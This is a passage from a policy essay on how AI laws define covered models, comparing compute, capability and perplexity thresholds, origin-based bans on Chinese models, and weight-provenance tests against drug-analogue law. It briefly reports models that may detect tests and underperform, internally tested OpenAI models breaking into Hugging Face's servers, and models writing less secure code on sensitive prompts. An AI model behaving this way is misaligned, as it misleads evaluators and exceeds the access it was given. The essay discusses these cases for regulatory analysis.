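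Lawmakers have to decide which of those scores counts. Executive Order 14110 counted the higher one, since a model met its definition even if the developer added safeguards against dangerous use. The European Commission takes much the same view when a developer argues that its model is an exception. Counting the higher score is safer for deciding coverage, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal weights. But a law that used only that score would treat Fable and Mythos alike, giving Anthropic no legal reason to maintain the difference between them.

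Drug law places dilute codeine cough preparations in a less strict schedule than stronger codeine pills. An AI law could likewise use a model's score when tested without safeguards to decide whether the law covers the model, and its score with safeguards to decide who may use it.

### A similar ability from another developer

Anthropic had already held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack. From April 2026 the company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

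Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai), could also build complete exploits without human help. Unlike Mythos Preview, it is open-weight. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China cites this result as showing a level of skill "comparable to Mythos Preview".

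Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it helps that others have tested the model:

- CAISI, as Fasano and colleagues report, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment on 17 September.
- Irregular, an AI security company, ran it through 13 simulated attacks with several stages each. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though it still trailed the leaders.
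- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that it was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

These results leave little doubt that GLM-5.3 is good at this, but they don't establish that it equals Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 at 54.4 percent on a test called ExploitBench and Mythos 5 at 78.0 percent. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. If Z.ai's figures are right and Anthropic's comparison holds for ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was probably some way behind Mythos Preview too. "Comparable" may mean that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work, not that it succeeds as often.

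Whether a capability test covers GLM-5.3 depends heavily on the law's wording. The test in Executive Order 14110 would fit it well, because the model can find and exploit flaws automatically and the test does not require it to do so better than other models. The EU's capability test fits less well, because GLM-5.3 does not match the most advanced models on these tasks. An analogue clause that named Mythos Preview would lead to the kind of argument that chemists had over XLR-11.

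GLM-5.3 shows that an outsider can apply a functional test to an open-weight model without relying on anything the developer reports. It does not prove that compute thresholds fail, because test scores do not indicate how many operations the developer used, and the total may well be above 10^25.

### When nobody retests a modified model

GLM-5.3 is itself a modified model. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and wrote that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text. For GLM-5.3, this meant more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and more artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

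CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and rated the model's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the assessment was a good guide to the newest model in the series for about five weeks. If a law had let regulators test GLM-5.2 once and assume the result held for later versions, they would have missed the most important change.

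Z.ai made this change itself and publicized it. Someone else could make a similar change to the open weights without announcing it. The new version might then meet a capability definition, but no one would know until someone tested it, and testing every modified model on Hugging Face is not feasible. A regulator needs a rule for deciding which ones to retest. If that rule is based on the amount of compute used, as the EU's one-third rule is, the capability test has the same faults as the compute test.

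Losing safeguards takes much less work than gaining skills. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone could strip them from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. At the prices assumed earlier for Michigan's bill, $4,400 buys about 10^21 FLOP. For an original model at the EU's 10^25 threshold, an outsider becomes a new provider only above about 3.3 × 10^24, so

3.3 × 10^24 / 10^21 = 3,300

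and the modification is thousands of times too small to create any new duty.

Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by also covering models that someone could easily modify to have a dangerous ability. Testers would therefore examine the original model without its safeguards and after modest fine-tuning, and treat the results as applying to the many small variants people were likely to make. This puts the work on the original developer, who can do it once, before release. Such testing would not have predicted GLM-5.3, because large-scale reinforcement learning by a leading laboratory is not an easy modification.

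### How hard the testers try

A capability score depends on the test procedure as well as the model. In a timed exploit test that Baptista and Chen describe, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. A law with a threshold of 120 tasks would therefore cover GLM-5.3 under a six-hour limit but not a two-hour one. The time limit also affects the gap between the models, since GLM-5.3 completed 58 percent as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours but only 53 percent as many in six.

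The number of attempts matters too. Irregular counted a scenario as completed if GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

so the same model looks weak after one attempt and fairly capable after ten. An attacker can usually try more than once, which is a good reason to count this way, but a statute would have to specify it.

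A capability test's result also depends on the kind of task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models and found that it performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

Models can also score below their ability on a test. The testers may not have found the right instructions or tools, or the model may detect the test and behave differently. Fable 5's cyber score, for example, is far below what its underlying model can do, though this gap is harmless and fully disclosed. So although a high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one. Pharmacologists have an easier job because a molecule binds to a receptor the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

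Developers currently have a commercial reason to seek high scores. Z.ai published its exploit results alongside its coding results because both help to sell the model. If a high score brought legal duties, developers would have some reason to stop testing early. The EU's procedure for contesting the systemic-risk presumption already has this weakness, because the developer supplies the test results and benefits from low scores.

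### Knowing before training begins

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, SB 53's definitions should allow early determination, simplicity and outside verification. A capability test does badly on the first, but the section refers to what a person can determine before starting "to train or deploy" a model, and a developer can test a finished model before deploying it. That would be early enough for a duty to publish a safety report at release. It would be too late for a duty to protect the weights during training or to watch how a model behaves in internal tests, and the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released.

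Developers cannot always foresee the abilities that matter. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities as "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which suggests that they arose as a side effect of training for coding. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model on cyber tasks. Such training would have given Z.ai good reason to expect these capabilities, whereas it would have had much less warning if they were a side effect.

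Even so, the developer of a model is better placed than the seller of a drug analogue. Z.ai knew enough by 14 August to warn the public and postpone releasing the weights by two weeks, whereas the seller of a new drug may learn that it is an analogue only from a jury. Regulators, however, get late notice. CAISI published its assessment 34 days after the announcement, about three weeks after the weights were due. If an official finds at that point that an open-weight model is too dangerous, people will already have downloaded it.

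A compute test is much simpler than a capability test. But outsiders can verify a model's capabilities more easily than one might expect, at least for open-weight models. Government institutes in three countries, a security company and a rival developer all tested models from Z.ai without needing to see its training records. For a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access, particularly to a version without safeguards.

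Section 22757.14 also requires California's Department of Technology to take into account similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and to align with any federal definition so far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its threshold of 10^26 operations, the Department would find it harder to justify recommending a switch to a capability-based definition.

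### Perplexity as a compromise

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure in November 2026 that lies somewhere between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The measure depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

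loss = −(average of the logarithm of that probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values on either measure mean better prediction. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms and cleaner data, because these improve prediction without necessarily adding operations.

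OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 percent (e^−0.99) to 47 percent (e^−0.76). That seems a small change for such a large difference in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer might therefore forecast a model's loss accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

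Under Pachocki's plan, which was not a proposal for a statute, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a laboratory that reached the limit could keep improving its models with more of that training, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of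 about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's index of capability.

OpenAI's data support Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but could not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

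GLM-5.3 is an even clearer case, because it has exactly the same pretraining loss as GLM-5.2 if Z.ai is right that the two share a base model. A limit on loss would treat them the same, although Japan's AI Safety Institute found that one was more than twice as good as the other at developing exploits.

Outsiders would also struggle to verify a limit on loss. The test text has to stay secret, or it may enter the training data and make the score meaningless. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code and may divide text into tokens differently, so a loss of 0.8 at one company is not comparable with 0.8 at the other. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. These evaluators could keep one secret text and run every company's models on it, though this would require far more access than any of the American state laws now demand.

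Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful, and quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks it is much better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. That seems right for a first filter. A developer could measure loss at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, and a low loss would be an early sign that the finished model needs thorough capability tests. This would catch efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. The later stages of training would need a separate trigger, and Z.ai took only two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

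## Can a law follow a restricted model through its copies?

Some American rules restrict an AI model because of who made it, regardless of its training compute or abilities. They are the closest thing AI law has to the named lists in the drug schedules. Such a rule is easy to apply while a model keeps its maker's name. But anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and release it under a new name. The rule therefore needs to state whether it covers such copies, and officials need to be able to recognise them.

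### Successors and components

The main rule in force is section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It requires the Defense Department to remove certain AI from its systems and forbids contractors to use it on defence contracts. The text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, from the online archive of AI laws AGORA, covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, from anything High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from companies in which it holds at least 20 percent. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research or security testing.

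The section does not define "successor", and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the word raises complex questions. DeepSeek's own next model is clearly a successor. A harder case is R1 1776, which the US search company Perplexity made in 2025 by retraining DeepSeek's R1. "Developed by" seems to apply to successors too, so a model that an American company developed would be outside the ban. The government could answer that a contractor running R1 1776 is still using AI that DeepSeek developed, because DeepSeek did nearly all the training behind the weights. That seems the better reading for a lightly retrained copy, but it becomes less convincing the more the copy has changed.

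The wording can also have the opposite effect and cover a model trained mostly by another company. DeepSeek released some smaller models that it made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. Meta did most of the training, but the ban covers these models because DeepSeek developed them. US tobacco law avoids this problem by covering whatever a manufacturer derives from tobacco, but Section 1532 has no such clause.

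The section alone does not bar models from other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi. It only required the Secretary to "consider" issuing guidance against AI from companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or named on certain government lists. Contractors must avoid that AI only if the Secretary issues the guidance. Freshfields and Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, overstate the law when they describe a general ban on AI from those four countries. Legis1 adds that section 6604 of the same act requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

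Several bills use other wording:

- A Senate bill on DeepSeek would cover its app and "any successor application or service" from High Flyer or a company it owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Weights running on an American company's server are neither.
- The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a House bill described in *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers a Wide U.S. Policy Response*, would stop federal employees from using DeepSeek on government devices.
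- U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* would have a federal council list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The bill was introduced in June 2025 and was still in committee a year later, according to PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed the broadest wording. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause released in March, called for systems "developed and produced in the United States". Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes the draft's ban on "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". The clause would have excluded an American model built on Qwen and, read literally, an American model that used a software library from Canada.

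Industry objected, and GSA replaced the ban in June. Under the new draft, contractors must "maximize" their use of models that American companies develop and run, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft allows incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if they bring no security or foreign-control risk. This solves the problem of the Canadian library but raises a new one, because a Chinese base model, though an open-source component, is hardly incidental to a product that consists mostly of its weights.

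Congress can use clearer wording in the next defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Two House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and published their findings on 20 November 2026. The press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), lists the models' origin, their training and possible unauthorised distillation among the subjects of the inquiry. The committees used three companies as case studies.

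Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

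Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular tool for programmers. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

In roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, the committees did not accuse the three companies of breaking any law. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, covers only those pages. Composer 2 also shows how narrow the current defence ban is. Moonshot is not DeepSeek, so a contractor who writes code with Cursor is outside the ban unless the Secretary has issued guidance. Even with guidance, Anysphere could argue that it developed Composer 2 itself.

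The House Homeland Security Committee explains that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Each product inherits the original's training but shows no sign of where the model came from. Huawei's telecoms equipment, the chairmen's main comparison, was easy to find. Financial records are little help in tracing models, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model website over the previous year. Downloads don't measure use, though, because one download can end up in a product with millions of users and many are never used.

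*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and want the government to evaluate the models systematically. Two proposals deal directly with tracing. One is a standard for recording where a model came from, and the other is an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from either record, provided Anysphere filled it in honestly.

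### A public notice instead of a ban

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters reported on 18 November, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

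Airbnb replied that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. The Chinese embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

A disclosure rule would burden companies much less than a ban, but it would need the same definition of a Chinese model. Anysphere would have to know whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese, and Cursor's business customers would have to know whether they are "using" a Chinese model too. DoorDash's figures also suggest that the rule should set a minimum level of use. Without one, a company might have to disclose every model that an engineer had tried briefly.

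### The case against barring models by origin

Companies use these models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairmen gave the same reasons when they wrote to DoorDash in July, citing "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In the ranking that Bot Mutiny describes, the best American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that had to give up Qwen would therefore have to accept a weaker open model or pay for a closed one, and using a closed one would usually require sending its customers' data to another company.

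Some of the risks are also smaller when a company runs the weights itself. The committees accept that hosting a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A developer cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded, though it can stop releasing new ones.

Doubts about the Chinese state's role are also reasonable. OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek, urged the US government to act against the company, arguing that Beijing could force it to make its models do harm. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* noted that there was no direct evidence of state control. A restriction on use also does not stop attackers. The foreword to the House report describes breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, and no American procurement rule would have prevented them. Nor would such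 a rule have prevented Zhipu's GLM-5.3 from having the exploit-writing skills that evaluators found in it.

The best argument for a rule that follows copies is that they may inherit hidden behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This may be an unintended side effect of training the models to avoid those topics, but an ordinary test of coding ability would miss the flaw, and a fine-tuned copy might inherit it. If a regulator cannot test for a defect, a rule based on origin at least identifies which models might have it, and there is good reason to include their copies. This argument seems too weak to justify banning a customer-service assistant on an American server, but it is much stronger for software that controls a power grid.

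To increase American competition, the chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) that a bill Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

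### Comparing weights

If nobody discloses a model's lineage, investigators have to infer it from the model. The most direct way is to compare its weights with those of the suspected original. Before training, a developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers. Traces of those numbers survive even long training, and two models that began separately should not share them.

In 2025 Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, much as it doesn't matter in which order a company lists its employees. If two models began separately, unit 1 in one has no special connection with unit 1 in the other. The test works as follows:

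1. Measure how similar the two models are, unit by unit.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random, so that it behaves the same but its units are in a different order, and measure again.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often a shuffled version matches at least as well as the real one.

The chance of a result this extreme between unrelated models, known as the p-value, is

p = (1 + number of shuffled versions that match at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffled versions)

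If none of 999 shuffled versions matches as well as the original order, the p-value is 1/1,000. A regulator who treated that as proof would wrongly link about one in a thousand unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, including those where one model had undergone long fine-tuning.

This version assumes that the models share an architecture and that nobody has tried to disguise the copy. For harder cases, Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that matches units by how they respond to text. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but it still detected copies they had tried to disguise, and it could find a copied part inside a different model. For example, they used it to show how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1 8B to make the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

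A later 2025 paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *AWM*, reports perfect results on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included models with trillions of tokens of further training and models that developers had expanded from smaller ones. No false alarms in 90 is impressive but leaves some doubt. If the true rate were 3.3 percent, the chance of seeing none would still be

(1 − 0.033)^90 ≈ 0.05

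so the experiment can't rule out a rate of about 3 percent. A court might want better odds than that before it penalised a company.

None of these tests alone shows which model came first or whether both descend from a third. Release dates will often settle that. A court would also need a legal rule on how much of the original must remain, just as juries need some idea of what makes two molecules "substantially similar".

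### Pangu and Qwen

A similarity score is hard to interpret without an agreed baseline, as a dispute in July 2025 showed. Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. A group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

For each layer, HonestAGI measured how widely the weights in the attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) spread around their average. It then compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models, rather than comparing individual weights. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

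Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had not made the model by continuing to train another company's and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics of the paper reported that the same measurement also gave high scores to pairs of models with no known connection. If common design choices make the spread rise and fall in a similar way in most models, a score of 0.927 may be very weak evidence of copying. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu later accused the team of reusing other companies' models, but outsiders could not confirm the writer's identity.

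Neither the HonestAGI score alone nor Huawei's denial settles whether copying occurred. The shuffling test is more persuasive because it builds a baseline from the models themselves. With a summary score such as HonestAGI's, investigators would have to score many pairs of models known to be unrelated to tell whether 0.927 is unusual. Both sets of weights were public, so the dispute was about how to interpret the score. Outsiders could not have calculated it for a closed model.

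### Comparing representations and outputs

When a model reads a text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024 Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed *REEF*, a method that gives two models the same texts and compares how each model sorts them. If one model's representations of a recipe and a shopping list are close together and far from that of a legal contract, the method checks whether the same is true in the other model. Investigators don't have to match individual units, so the two models can have different sizes. Zhang and colleagues found that the similarity score stayed high after fine-tuning, merging and the removal of parts of a model. The weakness is that unrelated models trained on similar text may also learn to sort it similarly.

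Both approaches need access to the inside of the models. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) needs only their answers. It gives a suspected copy and its possible parent the same prompts and measures how often they produce the same next token. It then checks whether the suspect agrees with this parent significantly more often than with a set of unrelated models. On two collections with over 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct.

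That last figure would not carry over automatically to a regulator's work, because it depends on how common copies are. Take a tester that finds 85 percent of copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of other models, and run it on 10,000 models:

- If 1,000 are copies, it flags 850 of them and 90 innocent models, so 90 percent of its accusations are right.
- If only 100 are copies, it flags 85 of them and 99 innocent models, so more than half of its accusations are wrong.

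The models in the study were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Output tests are therefore better for deciding which products to inspect than for proving a violation.

The original developer can sometimes identify copies much more reliably. In another 2025 paper, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues used the fact that models remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. If how well a suspect model remembers the developer's training text follows the random order in which the developer presented it, coincidence is very unlikely. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of such a match between unrelated models was around one in 100 million or less. But the test requires the original developer's record of its training order.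 Meta could use the test to show that someone had copied Llama, while an American official looking for copies of DeepSeek's models would need DeepSeek's help.

| Method | Access needed | Fine-tuned copy | Merged model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Strong evidence | Should reveal any parent that supplied a large share | No evidence if the student began from random weights |
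| Comparing representations | Both models' internal activity | Good evidence | Good evidence, though less exact | Weak, since similar training data can have the same effect |
| Comparing outputs | Answers from both models | Useful for screening, with some errors | May point to one parent and miss another | Can suggest a likely teacher |
| Checking memory of training order | Answers, plus the original developer's records | Very strong evidence in most cases | Probably weaker as the parent's share falls | Little, unless the student memorised the same text |

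### Ability without shared weights

Weight tests fail on distilled models because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. A teacher with weights 2 and 3 turns any number x into 6x. A student trained only on the teacher's inputs and outputs might end up with weights 1 and 6, or 1.5 and 4. It would give exactly the same outputs as the teacher but share none of its weights. Language models have billions of weights, which allows vastly more ways to produce similar behaviour.

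A model's outputs can still carry traces of its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, also from 2025, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify teachers from their students' writing. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but students tended to copy their teachers' grammatical patterns. The method picks from a list of candidates, so it cannot identify a teacher missing from the list. A model calling itself ChatGPT is also weak evidence that ChatGPT was its teacher, because the web contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote.

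This matters to the American case against Chinese developers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In a letter to Airbnb that month, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) alleged "large-scale theft" by Chinese laboratories. Bot Mutiny reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September. In it, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns against American models, probably with their government's awareness. The House report describes the use of fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the models' answers.

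A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American claims groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. In July the Chinese commerce ministry accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

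Sources other than American officials support at least part of the American claim. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs in training. The practice is therefore hard to doubt, but the House report's conclusion that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on it is much less certain. Account records can show that a company collected millions of answers, but not how much worse its model would have been without them.

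If a law treated every distilled student as a copy of its teacher, many models would count as products of more than one country. A Chinese model trained partly on an American model's answers would be both Chinese and American, and an American company that fine-tuned it would add a third step to the chain. American officials have mostly talked about punishing the extraction instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distillation, though it had not done so by mid-November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign actors that extract "key technical features" from American models. For either measure, investigators could rely on records of who opened the accounts and what they asked, without having to prove that two models are alike.

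## Which lessons from drug law carry over to AI rules?

Drug law has a long record of what happens when people modify a restricted product, but that record helps AI regulators only if the two fields are alike in relevant ways. Little published work tests whether they are. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines people who modify other companies' models, and the preprint has an appendix on generic drugs and altered medicines. However, that appendix concerns the regulation of legitimate medicines, not bans on designer drugs.

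### Where the comparison holds

Drug law and AI rules both have to trade clear notice against wide reach. Williams and colleagues describe this trade-off for AI without mentioning the Analogue Act. Under a specific criterion, such as a compute limit, people who modify models know whether they are covered, but regulators have to keep updating it. A general criterion, such as having reason to believe that a change makes a model unacceptably risky, fits the law's purpose better but leaves people unsure whether it applies to them. The specific criterion roughly corresponds to the drug schedules, and the general one to the Analogue Act. The trade-off probably comes from writing legal definitions, not from chemistry, so this lesson seems safe to carry over.

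AI rules, like drug laws, also have exemptions that depend on a stated purpose. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The first exemption is harder to abuse than a "research chemical" label, because outsiders can usually see when a company releases a model. The second depends on purpose, so a company that let anyone download a model "for research only" would be in much the same position as a website selling bath salts.

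Congress's 2018 amendment to the Analogue Act suggests giving the label little weight and looking at how the seller behaves. For a model, a regulator could ask who was able to download it and whether the developer advertised it to businesses. New York's exemption for accredited universities is even simpler to apply, since anyone can check a university's accreditation.

Exempting AI models until their release creates a risk that is rare in drug law. A new compound does not leave the laboratory by itself, but OpenAI was still testing models internally when they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

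### Where it breaks down

Fentanyl is the same molecule whether a hospital or a dealer supplies it. Its effect depends on the dose and the person, but a buyer cannot give it new abilities by connecting it to other equipment. A model's abilities, by contrast, change with its tools, safeguards and further training. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* gives the example of connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency, which could create a serious risk without changing the model's weights.

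These changes can be large. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements that developers make after the main training run. Most of them raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done, and many beat a twentyfold increase, at little cost. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations would score like one trained with

5 × (2.5 × 10^25) = 1.25 × 10^26

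which is above California's threshold, while its actual compute would barely have moved. The gains apply to particular tests, so the model would not be five times larger in every respect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* raises a more basic difficulty. Researchers are working on models that keep learning, with weights that change constantly. A legal list that named such a model would describe it as it was on one day. (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this as an argument for regulating companies.)

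Copying is also far cheaper. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a download takes

140 × 8 / 1 = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes. A drug maker needs chemicals and equipment for every batch, so seizures and shop closures reduce supply at least for a while. Deleting one copy of a model does nothing to the others. Britain's success in closing shops therefore carries over only weakly: removing a model from the main download sites would put off casual users but not anyone who already had it.

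The third difference is who bears the burden. Under the Analogue Act, sellers can go to prison, while AI laws mostly require a few large companies to test, document and report. Those companies have lawyers and can ask the regulator what a rule means, so they can cope better with a somewhat vague test, and covering a harmless model by mistake does less damage. The drug record is most useful as a warning about extending these duties to thousands of small modifiers. Many of them would not know whether the rules covered them, much as a shopkeeper may not know whether a packet of incense is legal.

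### A test case

To compare the possible repairs, suppose a large company trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to bring it under both the EU's systemic-risk rules and California's SB 53. A firm of five people fine-tunes it to find flaws in customers' software, using 5 × 10^21 operations, which cost about $22,000 at the prices assumed earlier. The firm releases the derivative's weights under its own name and truthfully advertises that its version finds many more flaws than the original.

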